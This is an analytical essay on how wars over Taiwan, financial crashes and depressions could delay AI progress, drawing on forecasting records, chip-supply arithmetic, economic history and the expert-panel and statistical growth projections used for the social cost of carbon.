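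Forecasters think China is more likely to blockade Taiwan than to invade it. In November 2025, Metaculus gave a full-scale blockade a 40% chance of happening before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035, though only 90 people had forecast on that question, compared with 886 on the invasion question. A blockade might stop chip exports as completely as an invasion, but China could also lift it after a few weeks, before AI companies ran short of chips. A blockade, if it happened, should therefore be less likely than an invasion to delay AI progress.

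### How earlier Taiwan forecasts turned out

One older forecast gave a 5% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2025, and Metaculus resolved that question as No on 1 January 2025. Superforecasters gave a 14% chance of a conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years, and that period ended in July 2026 without one. Three months later, Liu (2026) argued in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that observers had overstated the danger.

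The third forecast gave a 23% chance of a conflict with at least 100 deaths by 2026. If that meant by the start of 2026, no such conflict happened. If it meant by the end of the year, about two months remained when Liu wrote in late October.

If none of the three events happened, the Brier scores would be 0.0025 for the 5% forecast, 0.020 for the 14% forecast and 0.053 for the 23% forecast. These are good scores, but a reckless forecaster who said 0% each time would have a perfect score of 0.

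The three forecasts also depend on almost the same event, so they amount to little more than one observation. An invasion in 2024 would probably have killed at least 100 people, and all three questions would have resolved as Yes together. The chance of seeing none of the three events would be about 77% if the chance of a conflict was 23%, and about 98% if it was 2%. A reader who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put 56% on the lower one, barely up from 50%.

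Testing a forecast of 14% takes many separate periods. If every five-year period carried a 14% risk of conflict, there would still be about a 5% chance of twenty in a row without one. A statistician would therefore need a century of peace across the strait to reject the 14% at the usual 5% significance level. A forecaster could build a good record on hundreds of unrelated questions much sooner, but that would be only indirect evidence about a war over Taiwan.

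### From lost chips to lost time

The other half of the calculation is the probability that a severe war would delay AI, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set at 75%. A war over Taiwan could delay AI mainly by disrupting the supply of chips. AI companies train models on tens of thousands of chips at once. Companies such as Nvidia design these chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Other factories then combine the chips with memory, and server makers build them into machines for data centers. Chips already on their way would still arrive after a war began, so the shortage would take some months to reach AI companies.

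Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depend on which chips count as advanced. McGuire and Ottinger, writing during Donald Trump's second term, put it at about 70%. Volný's figure for 2026 is more than 90% of the most advanced chips, close to the 92% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used for 2019. If the 2019 and 2026 figures are comparable, new factories abroad had hardly reduced the dependence on Taiwan in seven years.

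A simple calculation shows what the loss could mean. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, none wear out, and a war stops all Taiwanese production for three years. Without the war the stock would have grown eightfold. With it, growth depends on the share made elsewhere and on whether factories elsewhere can expand. The table gives the years of normal growth lost by the end of the three years:

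| Share made outside Taiwan | Output elsewhere stays flat | Output elsewhere doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 30% | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |

If output elsewhere stays flat, the dispute over Taiwan's share hardly matters, because an industry used to doubling every year loses most of its growth when its supply stops rising, even if it keeps 30% of that supply. How fast other countries can expand production matters more. That expansion could be slow, since a new factory takes years to build and any chips that a foreign plant sends to Taiwan for packaging would be stuck as well.

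Losing 2.8 years of chip growth would probably delay AI by less than 2.8 years, because researchers can keep improving their algorithms on the chips they already have, and companies could move chips from serving customers to training new models. But a war between China and the United States could damage more than chip supply. McGuire and Ottinger report that forecasters see a 62% chance of American intervention if China invades. They multiply a 37% chance of invasion, McGuire's lower figure of 50% for intervention and a 5% chance of escalation to get a 0.9% risk of nuclear war.

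Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected any arrival before 2043 to come most probably in the last five years. If arrival is equally likely in each of those years, a war before then would have to delay it by 3.75 years to give their 75% chance of derailment. A delay of 2.8 years would give 56%, and one of 1.4 years would give 28%. Their figure is plausible for a war that destroys factories but high for a blockade that leaves them standing.

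### Wars that hasten a technology

Governments at war also spend heavily on technologies that might help them win. The best-known case is American production in the Second World War. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity and military power, puts American output at over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this surge to study why products become cheaper. Costs usually fall as a factory's total past output rises, but it is hard to tell which causes which, because lower prices also attract more buyers. In wartime, military needs determined demand. Output also rose steeply and then fell, so the researchers could separate the effect of experience from improvements that would have come with time anyway.

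They estimated how far costs fell each month, how much was due to the passing of time, and how much came from experience, measured by cumulative output:

| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Share due to time | Saving when cumulative output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 6.6% | 33% | 14% |
| Cost per unit of over 500 military products | 0.8% | 60% | 4% |
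| Prices in military contracts | 0.8% | 54% | 7% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to falling costs, so a large rise in demand can speed up the fall. The effect of experience is strongest for labour in the aircraft industry and much weaker for most other goods. If a war led factories to double their cumulative output four times, costs would fall by 45% at the first rate of saving in the table but by only 14% at the second. The result for contract prices is fragile, since the effect of experience disappears when each category of goods has its own time trend.

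The study provides limited evidence about AI. Most of the wartime factories made large numbers of a fixed design. The makers of the B-17 bomber, for instance, settled its basic design after building 134 of nearly 7,000 aircraft. Progress in AI depends on new chips and training methods. The researchers also had no product-level data on research spending. American factories were out of the enemy's reach, but in a war over Taiwan the most important chip factories would be in the war zone, and extra money could not replace them quickly.

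War can also divert resources from industries that a government considers less urgent. *Engines of Power* describes how American officials restricted civilian electricity use in key industrial centers during the First World War so that war industries would have enough. During the Second World War, real private investment in the US fell by 64% between 1941 and 1943, according to figures from the economist Robert Higgs quoted in The Daily Signal. Private companies pay for most AI data centers today. In a war, a government could ration their chips and power, or take them over for a military AI programme and give that programme priority over everything else.

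In the earlier example, a 50% forecast fell to about 41% after allowing for a 35% chance of war and a 50% chance that a war would delay AI past the date. If in one war in ten such a programme brought forward an AI that would otherwise have missed the date, the forecast would rise by 1.75 points, to 43%. The speed-up would cancel the delay completely only if this happened in half of all wars. That seems unlikely for a war that closes Taiwan's factories, but more plausible for a conflict that frightens governments and leaves the factories running.

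## Financial crashes and the money behind AI

A financial crash might leave the factories that make AI chips with too few customers, whereas a war over Taiwan could destroy the factories themselves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accounted for the risk of a crash with a single factor, a 5% chance that a severe depression derails AGI. But "a crash" could also mean a steep fall in share prices or a banking crisis. These events and depressions happen at different rates and would affect AI companies differently.

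### How often each one happens

Barro and Ursúa (2009), in *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, used long records from 30 countries to study how often crashes and depressions occur together. They define a crash as a stock return of −25% or worse after inflation, sometimes over several years, and a depression as a fall of at least 10% in output or consumption. A major depression is a fall of at least 25%.

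The economists Jordà, Schularick and Taylor compiled a widely used list of banking crises in 17 countries from written accounts and the advice of country experts. Macro Hive's *literature agrees financial crises are predictable* reports that the list has 90 crises between 1870 and 2016, an average of 3.6% a year per country. Hardly any crises happened between 1939 and 1973, so the rate depends on the period. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, get 2.6% a year from the same list for the years since 1950. They prefer a newer list by Baron, Verner and Xiong, who also looked at bank share prices and found crises that earlier lists had missed.

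| Event | Definition | Annual rate | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market crash | Real return of −25% or worse | At least 5.6% | At least 44% |
| Banking crisis, older list | Bank runs, failures or rescues in written accounts | 2.6% | 23% |
| Banking crisis, newer list | Bank shares down over 30% with widespread failures, or a panic | 4.0% | 34% |
| Depression | Output or consumption down 10% or more | At least 2.4% | At least 22% |

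The rates for crashes and depressions come from dividing 232 crashes and 100 depressions by the number of years in the record. These rates are minimums because the year count starts in 1870 for every country, although some countries' records start later.

The United States has had fewer depressions than the average country. Barro's *What Are the Odds of a Depression?* counts two since 1870, the Great Depression and a 16% decline between 1917 and 1921. That is a rate of 1.4% a year, almost three times the rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took from the Great Depression alone. The influenza pandemic probably caused much of the earlier decline, so a forecaster who already has a factor for pandemics would be counting the pandemic's effect twice.

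Wars create a similar overlap. About 31% of the crashes came with a depression and 10% with a major one, but outside wartime the figures were only 22% and 3%, according to *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*. The paper's counts imply that roughly 70% of wartime crashes came with a depression. A forecaster with a separate factor for war should therefore use the non-wartime figures.

In March 2009, with share prices already down steeply, Barro used this research to put the chance of an American depression at about one in five. The New Republic's *Sizing Up The Odds Of A Depression* objected that he had pooled rich countries since 1945 with everyone else, although their experience had been very different. American output fell by about 4% in that recession, well short of the 10% fall that Barro counts as a depression. His Brier score is 0.04, and a critic who had said 5% would have scored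 a better 0.0025. One outcome isn't enough to tell whose method was better, since a one-in-five event usually doesn't happen.

### A warning from credit and share prices

An average rate doesn't reflect whether the economy is currently in a boom. After the 2008 crisis, the three American officials who had managed the response all called such crises unpredictable. Greenwood and colleagues tested that view using data from 42 countries for 1950 to 2016.

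They first measured how much business debt had grown over three years relative to GDP, and how much share prices had risen after inflation. A country entered the "red zone" if its debt growth was in the top fifth of the sample and its share-price growth in the top third. This meant debt had to rise by at least 9 percentage points of GDP and real share prices by about 30%. They defined a second red zone in the same way for household debt and house prices. Then they counted how often a banking crisis followed.

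| Business debt and share prices over the past three years | Crisis within one year | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rising fast (the red zone) | 13.3% | 26.7% | 45.3% |
| Debt rising fast, shares weak | 6.4% | 14.7% | 19.3% |
| Both in the middle of their range | 4.5% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Shares rising fast, debt growth in the lowest fifth | 2.1% | 8.3% | 11.5% |

Rising share prices alone add little to the risk of a financial crash, but when cheap credit is pushing them up, the risk over three years is more than five times as high as in a middling period. The three-year risk in the household red zone is 37%. The risk is higher still when both warnings occur together, but that has happened only 19 times, mostly in famous cases such as Japan in the late 1980s.

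The method also raises many false alarms. Judging from the percentages, the business warning was on in about 75 country-years, and in 41 of them no crisis followed within three years. For households, 72 of 114 warnings were false. Some false alarms were just early. Sweden was in the business red zone from 1987 to 1989 and had a crisis in 1991, so the 1987 warning counts as false and the next two as correct. Sweden entered the zone again in 1998, ten years before its next crisis. Warnings also come in streaks, as Sweden's did from 1987 to 1989, so the 75 country-years provide far fewer than 75 independent tests.

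The two warnings together missed 36% of crises, but they still predict crises much better than a constant rate does, and they don't depend much on hindsight. When Greenwood and colleagues set the thresholds using only data available at the time, being in the business red zone raised the risk over three years by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 in the main analysis. Leaving out data after 2000 barely changed the result for businesses. In a version that also counts how many other countries are overheating, the estimated risk for the United States rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006, the year before the crisis began.

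### Whether the warning applies to the AI boom

American share prices have risen fast enough to meet one half of the test. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from about 4,550 in November 2023 to near 7,000 three years later, despite a steep fall. If consumer prices rose by about 10% over that period, the gain after inflation is about 40%.

The United States is outside both red zones because its debt is not growing fast enough. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, published its twice-yearly financial stability report on 13 November 2026. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary, reports that business debt was still slowly falling relative to GDP, though from a high level. Household debt was below its historical median and also falling. When shares have risen fast while debt growth was weak, as in the United States now, a banking crisis has followed within three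 years in 9% to 12% of cases, close to the average for all periods.

Total debt may be a misleading measure here because technology companies have taken on large commitments that don't count as debt. The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. A large company signs a long lease on a data center that someone else will build, and the builder uses the lease to get a loan. Seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started yet. They also have more than $2 trillion in guarantees and in contracts that oblige them to pay whether or not they use what they ordered.

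These commitments come to about 9% of American GDP, close to the three-year rise in debt that defines the red zone. Counting all of them would overstate the rise, because some probably date from before the three-year window and a contract to buy electricity is not a loan. Other business debt has been shrinking relative to GDP, which offsets part of the increase. The warning would probably stay off, but by a smaller margin than under the official debt figures.

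The red zone also predicts trouble at banks, but an AI crash could happen without any. Greenwood and colleagues note that business warnings in the late 1990s, during the dot-com boom, were all false alarms. Share prices then collapsed, but the banks survived. Banks may be more exposed this time. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion at stake in technology firms, data-center developers, related financing vehicles and utilities.

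### Forecasts made during the fall of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, which left it more than 10% below its high of 6 October. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* attributes the decline partly to doubts about heavy AI spending and partly to election victories by candidates who want to slow data-center construction. Nvidia shares had lost more than 30% that month, though some of the fall followed the sudden departure of the company's chief executive. *S&P 500 falls 10% from record, entering correction as AI trade unravels* (Nazareth, 2026) gives expected interest-rate rises and tighter regulation as further reasons to doubt that the spending can last.

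CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) cites two optimists. Chris Larkin of the broker E*TRADE said that only five of the 15 falls of this size since 1983 had reached 20%. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, thought that investors were giving up on the idea of unlimited AI spending but that the wider rise in share prices was not over.

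Krugman argues in *After the Bubble Bursts* that if AI is a bubble and it bursts, a recession will almost surely follow, probably a worse one than after the dot-com boom. He expects a slow recovery and years of high unemployment, but deliberately leaves open whether AI is a bubble. Au, in *The AI boom is showing signs of a bubble*, is more willing to call it one because companies are borrowing heavily to serve demand that may not arrive.

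None of these forecasts gives a probability that AI investment will crash by a stated date, so nobody will be able to score them. Larkin's count comes closest, with a base rate of one in three for a 20% fall. It covers only 15 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 62%. Barro and Ursúa also define a crash as a fall larger than 20%.

In a survey in the Federal Reserve's report, 87% of respondents (about 20 of only 23 people) named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). This figure is not a forecast of a crisis because, as with the poll of scholars about Taiwan, every respondent could name AI as a risk while thinking a crisis unlikely.

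### From share prices to computing power

A fall in share prices slows AI by making it harder to raise money for new chips, but it doesn't remove the chips already in data centers. The best way to estimate the size of the slowdown is to look at where the money comes from now.

Spending is very large, with Nvidia's data-center revenue at $89 billion in a single quarter, or about $356 billion a year. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing grew from under 6% to about 31% of the debt issued by creditworthy companies outside the financial sector. The largest cloud companies have also funded their spending from strong cash flow, which limited their need to borrow, at least until this year.

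Smaller companies depend more on lenders. CoreWeave, for example, borrows to buy AI chips and rents out their computing power. Au reports that some of its bonds yielded about 15% in October 2026, a sign that investors doubted it would repay them. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders had become reluctant to take on more AI debt and that companies had shelved planned bond sales. The credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029.

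The same money can also circulate among AI companies. Nvidia invests in CoreWeave, sells it chips and has agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. If final demand is weaker than expected, Nvidia could lose a customer and its investment while also having to pay for the unsold capacity. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that such arrangements make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

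The long contracts oblige rich companies to keep paying for data centers after a crash, which would protect builders and lenders for a while. The Federal Reserve expects the largest firms to absorb some of the losses in this way. But money that Microsoft or Amazon must spend on unwanted leases cannot go toward new chips.

A simple calculation shows how much growth a crash could cost. As in the example for Taiwan, suppose the world's stock of AI chips normally doubles every year and none wear out. After a crash, orders fall to a lower level and stay there for two or three years. The table gives the years of normal growth lost:

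| Yearly chip orders after the crash | For two years | For three years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the year before | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Half as many | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| A quarter as many | 1.7 | 2.5 |

If profits pay for half of all chips and lending stops completely, orders fall by half. If profits pay for a larger share, orders fall less, as long as those profits continue. Even a crash that only stops orders from growing sets growth back by a year over two years, because the normal trend requires orders to keep doubling.

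Better chips would shorten the delay from a crash. If each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year, two years of flat spending would set growth back by 0.6 years instead of 1.0, and halved spending would set it back by 1.1 years instead of 1.4. As with a war over Taiwan, AI progress should be delayed less than chip growth.

These losses suggest that an ordinary crash has a fairly low probability of delaying arrival past the end of the forecast window. For a ten-year window, a 1.4-year delay has a 14% chance of doing so if arrival is equally likely throughout, and 28% if it is equally likely throughout the second half and can't come earlier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed 50% for a depression, which would presumably last longer.

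To combine the risks of a crash and a depression, it is better to split crashes by whether they lead to a depression than to multiply two separate factors, because 71 of Barro and Ursúa's 100 depressions came with a crash. Suppose there is a 44% chance of a crash in ten years, and 22% of crashes lead to a depression. If the probability of delay is 50% for those crashes and 14% for the rest, the chance of derailment is 0.44 × (0.22 × 0.5 + 0.78 × 0.14) = 9.6%. This lowers a 50% forecast to 45.2%, which is probably too large a reduction, because many stock-market crashes would not halve orders for AI chips.

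### Innovation in the Great Depression

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on the fall in American patent applications during the Great Depression to estimate the probability of delay. This is some evidence, but applications also depend on whether inventors can pay the fees and expect to sell anything, so applications can fall faster than the supply of ideas.

The economic historian Alexander Field reached almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that 1929 to 1941 was the most technologically progressive of any comparable period in American history. He estimated that total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and machinery can't explain, grew by about 2.3% a year in that period, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s and 1.9% in the boom from 1948 to 1973. Manufacturers increased their research staff from about 11,000 people in 1933 to 28,000 in 1940. Governments were building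 a road network, which made trucking more productive, and railways under financial pressure learned to carry freight with fewer workers and wagons.

Later work by the economists Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer weakens the claim. Using better measures of workers' skills and covering more industries, they found slower productivity growth in the 1930s and rejected the idea that they were the best decade of the century. Even by their estimates, technology advanced considerably while the economy was depressed.

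Private investment fell by more than four fifths between 1929 and 1932. Industrial laboratories could keep working because they mainly needed salaries and modest equipment, and their discoveries could wait for better times to reach a factory. Today's AI companies need enormous investment to do the research itself. A depression on the scale of the 1930s would probably spare much of the work on algorithms but stop most of the growth in computing power. The patent figures are therefore a poor reason for a 50% probability of delay, even though 50% may be about right.

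### Internet traffic and computers after 2000

The dot-com crash is a closer parallel. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting traffic to grow far faster than it did. The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Capital spending by American telecom companies fell by about half, and WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt.

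Internet traffic kept growing, and roughly doubled on the main American networks in 2001 and again in 2002, according to estimates by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. This was possible because the boom had left far more cable than anyone was using. The Irish Times makes the same point about railways: many of the builders went bankrupt, but trains still transformed the economy.

AI timelines are about how capable a technology becomes, so computing performance is a better comparison than traffic, which measures use. Computing performance held up too. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, but the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers rose almost sixfold between June 2000 and June 2003, or about 80% a year, close to its usual pace at the time. Governments paid for many of these machines. Japan's Earth Simulator, which became the fastest in 2002, was a public project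 planned before the crash. Chipmakers were also still developing new designs and manufacturing methods that they had paid for in better years.

On this evidence, a delay probability of 14% for a crash without a depression looks too high. But there are two reasons to expect a larger effect on AI. First, AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, whereas unused fibre stays useful for decades, so the excess cable of 2000 could carry the traffic of 2005. Second, training a much larger AI model requires more chips than the industry has now, whereas traffic could double on cable that was already in the ground. A bankrupt data-center company's chips would be sold cheaply to someone else, but that wouldn't increase the total.

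### Whether the lost growth comes back

After a crisis, AI could return to its old trend, so that the delay disappears, or resume its old growth rate from a lower starting point, so that the delay is permanent. Evidence from whole economies favours the second pattern. Greenwood and colleagues, summarising work by the economists Cerra and Saxena, write that growth usually recovers after a crisis but output often never returns to its earlier path.

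Cerra and Saxena estimate that a typical banking crisis lowers output by about 7.5%. An economy growing at 3% a year needs more than two and a half years to make up that loss, so it reaches every later level of output that much later. The same percentage loss would matter far less to the stock of AI chips, which grows much faster. If the stock doubles every year, a permanent loss of 7.5% delays it by about six weeks, and a permanent loss of half delays it by one year. A crash therefore has to cut chip purchases very deeply, or for several years, to delay AI milestones by much.

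Sufi and Taylor conclude that part of that loss comes from imbalances that built up during the preceding boom, such as too much borrowing, rather than from the crisis itself. If the AI boom is a bubble, some of the recent growth in chip purchases was unsustainable, and extending the 2024–2026 trend makes F, the chance of arrival without a shock, too high. Lowering F to correct for unsustainable spending, then lowering the forecast again for a crash that returns spending to a sustainable path, would count the same problem twice.

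## Long-run economic growth: an expert panel beside a statistical model

Economists who project incomes over centuries face the same problem with wars and crashes as AI forecasters do. American agencies use such projections to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Because the gas stays in the atmosphere for a long time, the estimate has to cover incomes up to about 2300.

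*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes how the research organisation Resources for the Future built its growth projections from an expert panel and a statistical model. Each expert gave a range of future incomes wide enough to allow for events such as war or pandemic, and explained what could produce the extremes. The researchers did not ask for separate probabilities of these events. The experts also answered test questions, which provided some check on their judgement that the unexplained adjustments in many AI timelines lack.

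### The panel and the disasters it had in mind

Ten economists gave video interviews of about two hours each in 2019 and 2020. They included Robert Gordon, who argues that the most productive inventions have already been made, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects digital technology to speed up growth. They forecast GDP per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For each date they gave a 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentile. The 1st percentile is the level that the expert thinks the true figure has only a 1% chance of falling below.

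A rare disaster affects mainly the lowest percentiles. Suppose an expert expects growth of 1.5% a year without a disaster, with a bell-shaped uncertainty of 0.6 points either way (one standard deviation). The expert then allows for a 4% chance of a disaster that would leave average growth at −1%:

| Percentile | Growth, disasters ignored | Growth, disaster included |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.50% | 1.47% |
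| 10th | 0.73% | 0.58% |
| 5th | 0.51% | 0.11% |
| 1st | 0.10% | −1.00% |

A survey that asked only for a best guess would miss the disaster almost entirely.

The experts most often attributed their low figures to climate change, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and global health crises. For their high figures, they most often cited rapid technological progress, then regional cooperation and medical advances. Most of their medians were below the growth rate of the past hundred years. That fits other long-range projections, which generally show growth in global income per person continuing to slow (Liu and McKibbin, 2025, *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*). Some of the widest ranges came from experts who deliberately included events with no full historical precedent.

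The recorded reasons don't include the probability that each expert gave to a war, so readers can't substitute their own.

The results are also conditional on global civilisation surviving. Rennert and colleagues left out one expert's figures, which allowed for events that would end it, because they considered such events outside the survey's scope and incompatible with the assumptions of federal policy analysis. They also found that these figures pulled the combined range towards extreme values. Leaving them out is defensible when setting a carbon price, but anyone reusing the projections for an unconditional forecast would have to add the risk of those catastrophes back.

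The other condition was that the experts exclude damage from further warming, because a later step of the calculation adds it. Two of them supplied adjusted figures, but several others said they could not separate climate change from everything else that might slow growth. The final estimate may therefore count some climate damage twice.

### How Cooke's classical model scores an expert

The project combined the answers with a method that one of its members, the mathematician Roger Cooke, had developed. The method is called the classical model because it treats each expert like a hypothesis in a classical statistical test.

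Experts first answer questions from their field to which the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% in the highest.

The accuracy score measures how far the results differ from these shares. If p is the expected share in a band and s is the actual share, the discrepancy is the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four bands, with an empty band counting as zero. The organisers multiply it by twice the number of questions and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, so 1 is the best possible score and values near 0 are poor.

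Scoring accuracy alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so the method also scores how informative the ranges are. For each question, the organisers take an interval that contains all the experts' answers and the true value. Each expert's answer divides this interval into bands, where p is the probability the expert gives a band and r is the share of the interval's width that the band covers. Informativeness is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the bands, averaged over the questions. It rises as the expert puts more probability on a narrower part of the interval.

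An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness, but it is zero if their accuracy falls below a cut-off, often 0.05. With a cut-off, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they believe.

Suppose Ann and Ben answer ten questions about growth rates. On every question the interval runs from −2.5% to 7.5%, and each of them gives the same percentiles throughout:

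| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 0%, 2.5%, 5% | 1.5%, 2.5%, 3.5% |
| True answers in the four bands | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy × informativeness | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 68% | 32% |

Ben's ranges are about three times as informative as Ann's, but four of the ten true answers fell outside them, and he should have expected only one. Ann gets twice Ben's weight because she was more accurate.

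The combined forecast is a weighted average of Ann's and Ben's probabilities. If they give the same percentiles for a new question, Ben puts 5% on growth below 1.5%, and Ann puts about 32% on it, assuming her probability is spread evenly between her percentiles. The combined probability is 23%, compared with 18.5% with equal weights.

With so few questions, one answer can matter a lot. If a fifth true answer had fallen outside Ben's ranges, his accuracy would have dropped to 0.014, and a cut-off of 0.05 would have removed him.

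### What the scores changed

The growth panel's eleven test questions covered the level and variability of growth since 1980 in China, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, the average error of five-year forecasts by the US Congressional Budget Office, and the cost of starting a business or the time to enforce a contract in rich and poor countries. One expert declined to take the test, so that expert's forecasts counted only towards the equal-weight combination.

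Rennert and colleagues report in an online appendix that the other nine had accuracy scores between 0.0003 and 0.71. Six passed the cut-off of 0.05 and received weights from 3% to 30%. That was an unusually good result, since three quarters of the 530 experts in 49 other studies that used the method would have failed.

The researchers kept the conventional cut-off of 0.05, partly because removing any one of the nine experts made little difference at that level. The cut-off that gave the combined forecast its best score would have put all the weight on a single expert.

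| Combination | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The difference in accuracy is trivial. Judging by the scores, all eleven true answers fell within the 90% ranges of both combinations, and the gap comes from one more answer falling on the other side of the median. The main gain was narrower ranges. By the appendix's rough rule, halving the informativeness doubles the width of a range, so the equal-weight ranges were perhaps 70% wider.

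Equal weights gave a somewhat higher median forecast for growth at every date, but the two medians had almost converged by 2300, the most distant date.

### Whether test scores carry over to other questions

Performance weights tend to look good on the questions used to set them, so a fairer test is to set them on some of the questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. Rennert and colleagues cite studies of this kind in which performance weights beat equal weights, though Cooke was an author of the main ones.

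The decision analyst Robert Clemen disputed the claim in 2008. He left out one question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights on the omitted question. Cooke's side replied that this test is biased, because removing a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight, and the combination is then scored on that same question. Leaving out larger groups of questions reduces the problem, and the studies that favoured performance weights did this.

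Even a clear win on such tests would only show that experts who do well on some quiz questions do well on similar ones. None of the eleven questions concerned a war or a pandemic, and all asked about figures already on record. The questions also did not test the experts' 1st percentiles, where a rare disaster has its largest effect. If the experts had given a perfectly calibrated 1st percentile for each question, there would have been a 90% chance that none of the eleven true answers fell below it.

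Rennert and colleagues also tested whether some experts were more skilled than others or just luckier. They shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times to create panels of imaginary experts with no consistent skill, and scored each panel. In about 64% of these panels, the best imaginary expert was at least as accurate as the best real one. The worst real expert was less accurate than the worst imaginary one in 91% of the panels according to the appendix's table, but in 100% according to its text. The usual threshold for significance is 95%.

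The experts did differ reliably in how wide they made their ranges. But accuracy influences the weights most, and the table's figures show that the differences in accuracy could have been luck.

### How the statistical model uses past growth

The project's statistical forecasts came from *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* by Müller, Stock and Watson (2019). They used data on GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, though many of the records start in 1950. They first smoothed out movements shorter than about 15 years, such as ordinary recessions, so the model covers only longer swings.

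The model divides each country's income into a common path, close to the average for OECD countries, and the country's own gap from that path. The gap tends to close, but this often takes centuries. Along the common path, good and bad years largely cancel out over a long period. But the underlying growth rate can also drift up or down and stay there for generations, and forecast errors from these shifts accumulate.

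Simulating many possible futures gives a median growth rate of 1.9% a year for the common path over the next century, with a two-in-three chance that the rate falls between 0.9% and 2.7%. Over a hundred years, incomes would grow to about 2.4 times their starting level at the lower rate and about 14 times at the higher rate.

The data include two world wars and the Great Depression, so the model allows for some macro-shocks, to the extent that they changed growth for long enough to remain after the smoothing. It has no separate probability for a war, and its data include no disaster worse than those of the twentieth century.

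The statistical model's range also depends on judgement, so comparing it with the expert panel's range is partly a comparison of two sets of expert judgements. The width of the model's range depends mainly on how much the underlying growth rate can drift, and 118 years of data contain too few long swings to measure this. Müller and colleagues started by assuming that this drift had a standard deviation of between 0.1 and 2 percentage points, most probably around 1, and the data hardly changed that assumption. When they assumed more drift, the range widened and the median fell, because the model then gave more weight to the recent slowdown in rich countries.

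They also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1977, 1987 or 1997 and forecasting the following decades. In the forecasts from 1977, about half of countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their forecast ranges, measured relative to the common path, when only a quarter should have. The later debt crises in Latin America and the collapse of the Soviet bloc may explain part of the miss. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were reasonably well calibrated. There were only six overlapping forecasts of the common path itself, too few to reveal much.

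### Combining the model with the panel

At all four dates, the panel's combined forecasts had lower medians and narrower ranges than the model's. This is surprising, because experts were consulted partly so that they could include events missing from the data. Some experts gave very wide ranges, but the combined ranges were still narrower than the model's, at least after the expert who had allowed for the end of civilisation was excluded.

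In the tails of the model's forecast, growth averaged less than −1% or more than 5% a year until 2300. These extremes were hard to believe. At 5%, for example, income per person would pass $10 billion. The project trimmed the tails, partly because no country in the historical data had grown by less than −1% or more than 3% a year for a century.

The panel's combined forecast also went beyond that record. Its 1st and 99th percentiles for annual growth from 2020 to 2300 were −0.6% and 4.4%. Incomes would fall by about four fifths at the lower rate and grow about 170,000-fold at the higher one, to roughly $7 billion per person in today's OECD countries. That upper figure is implausible, though slightly less extreme than the statistical model's.

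The project combined the two sources by adjusting the probabilities of 2,000 simulated futures from the model to match a set of target percentiles. If 10% of the futures fell below some income level and the target was 5%, each of those futures would count about half as much. The project repeated these adjustments until the targets for several dates were met at once. This method kept the model's detailed links between countries, which the experts had no time to estimate.

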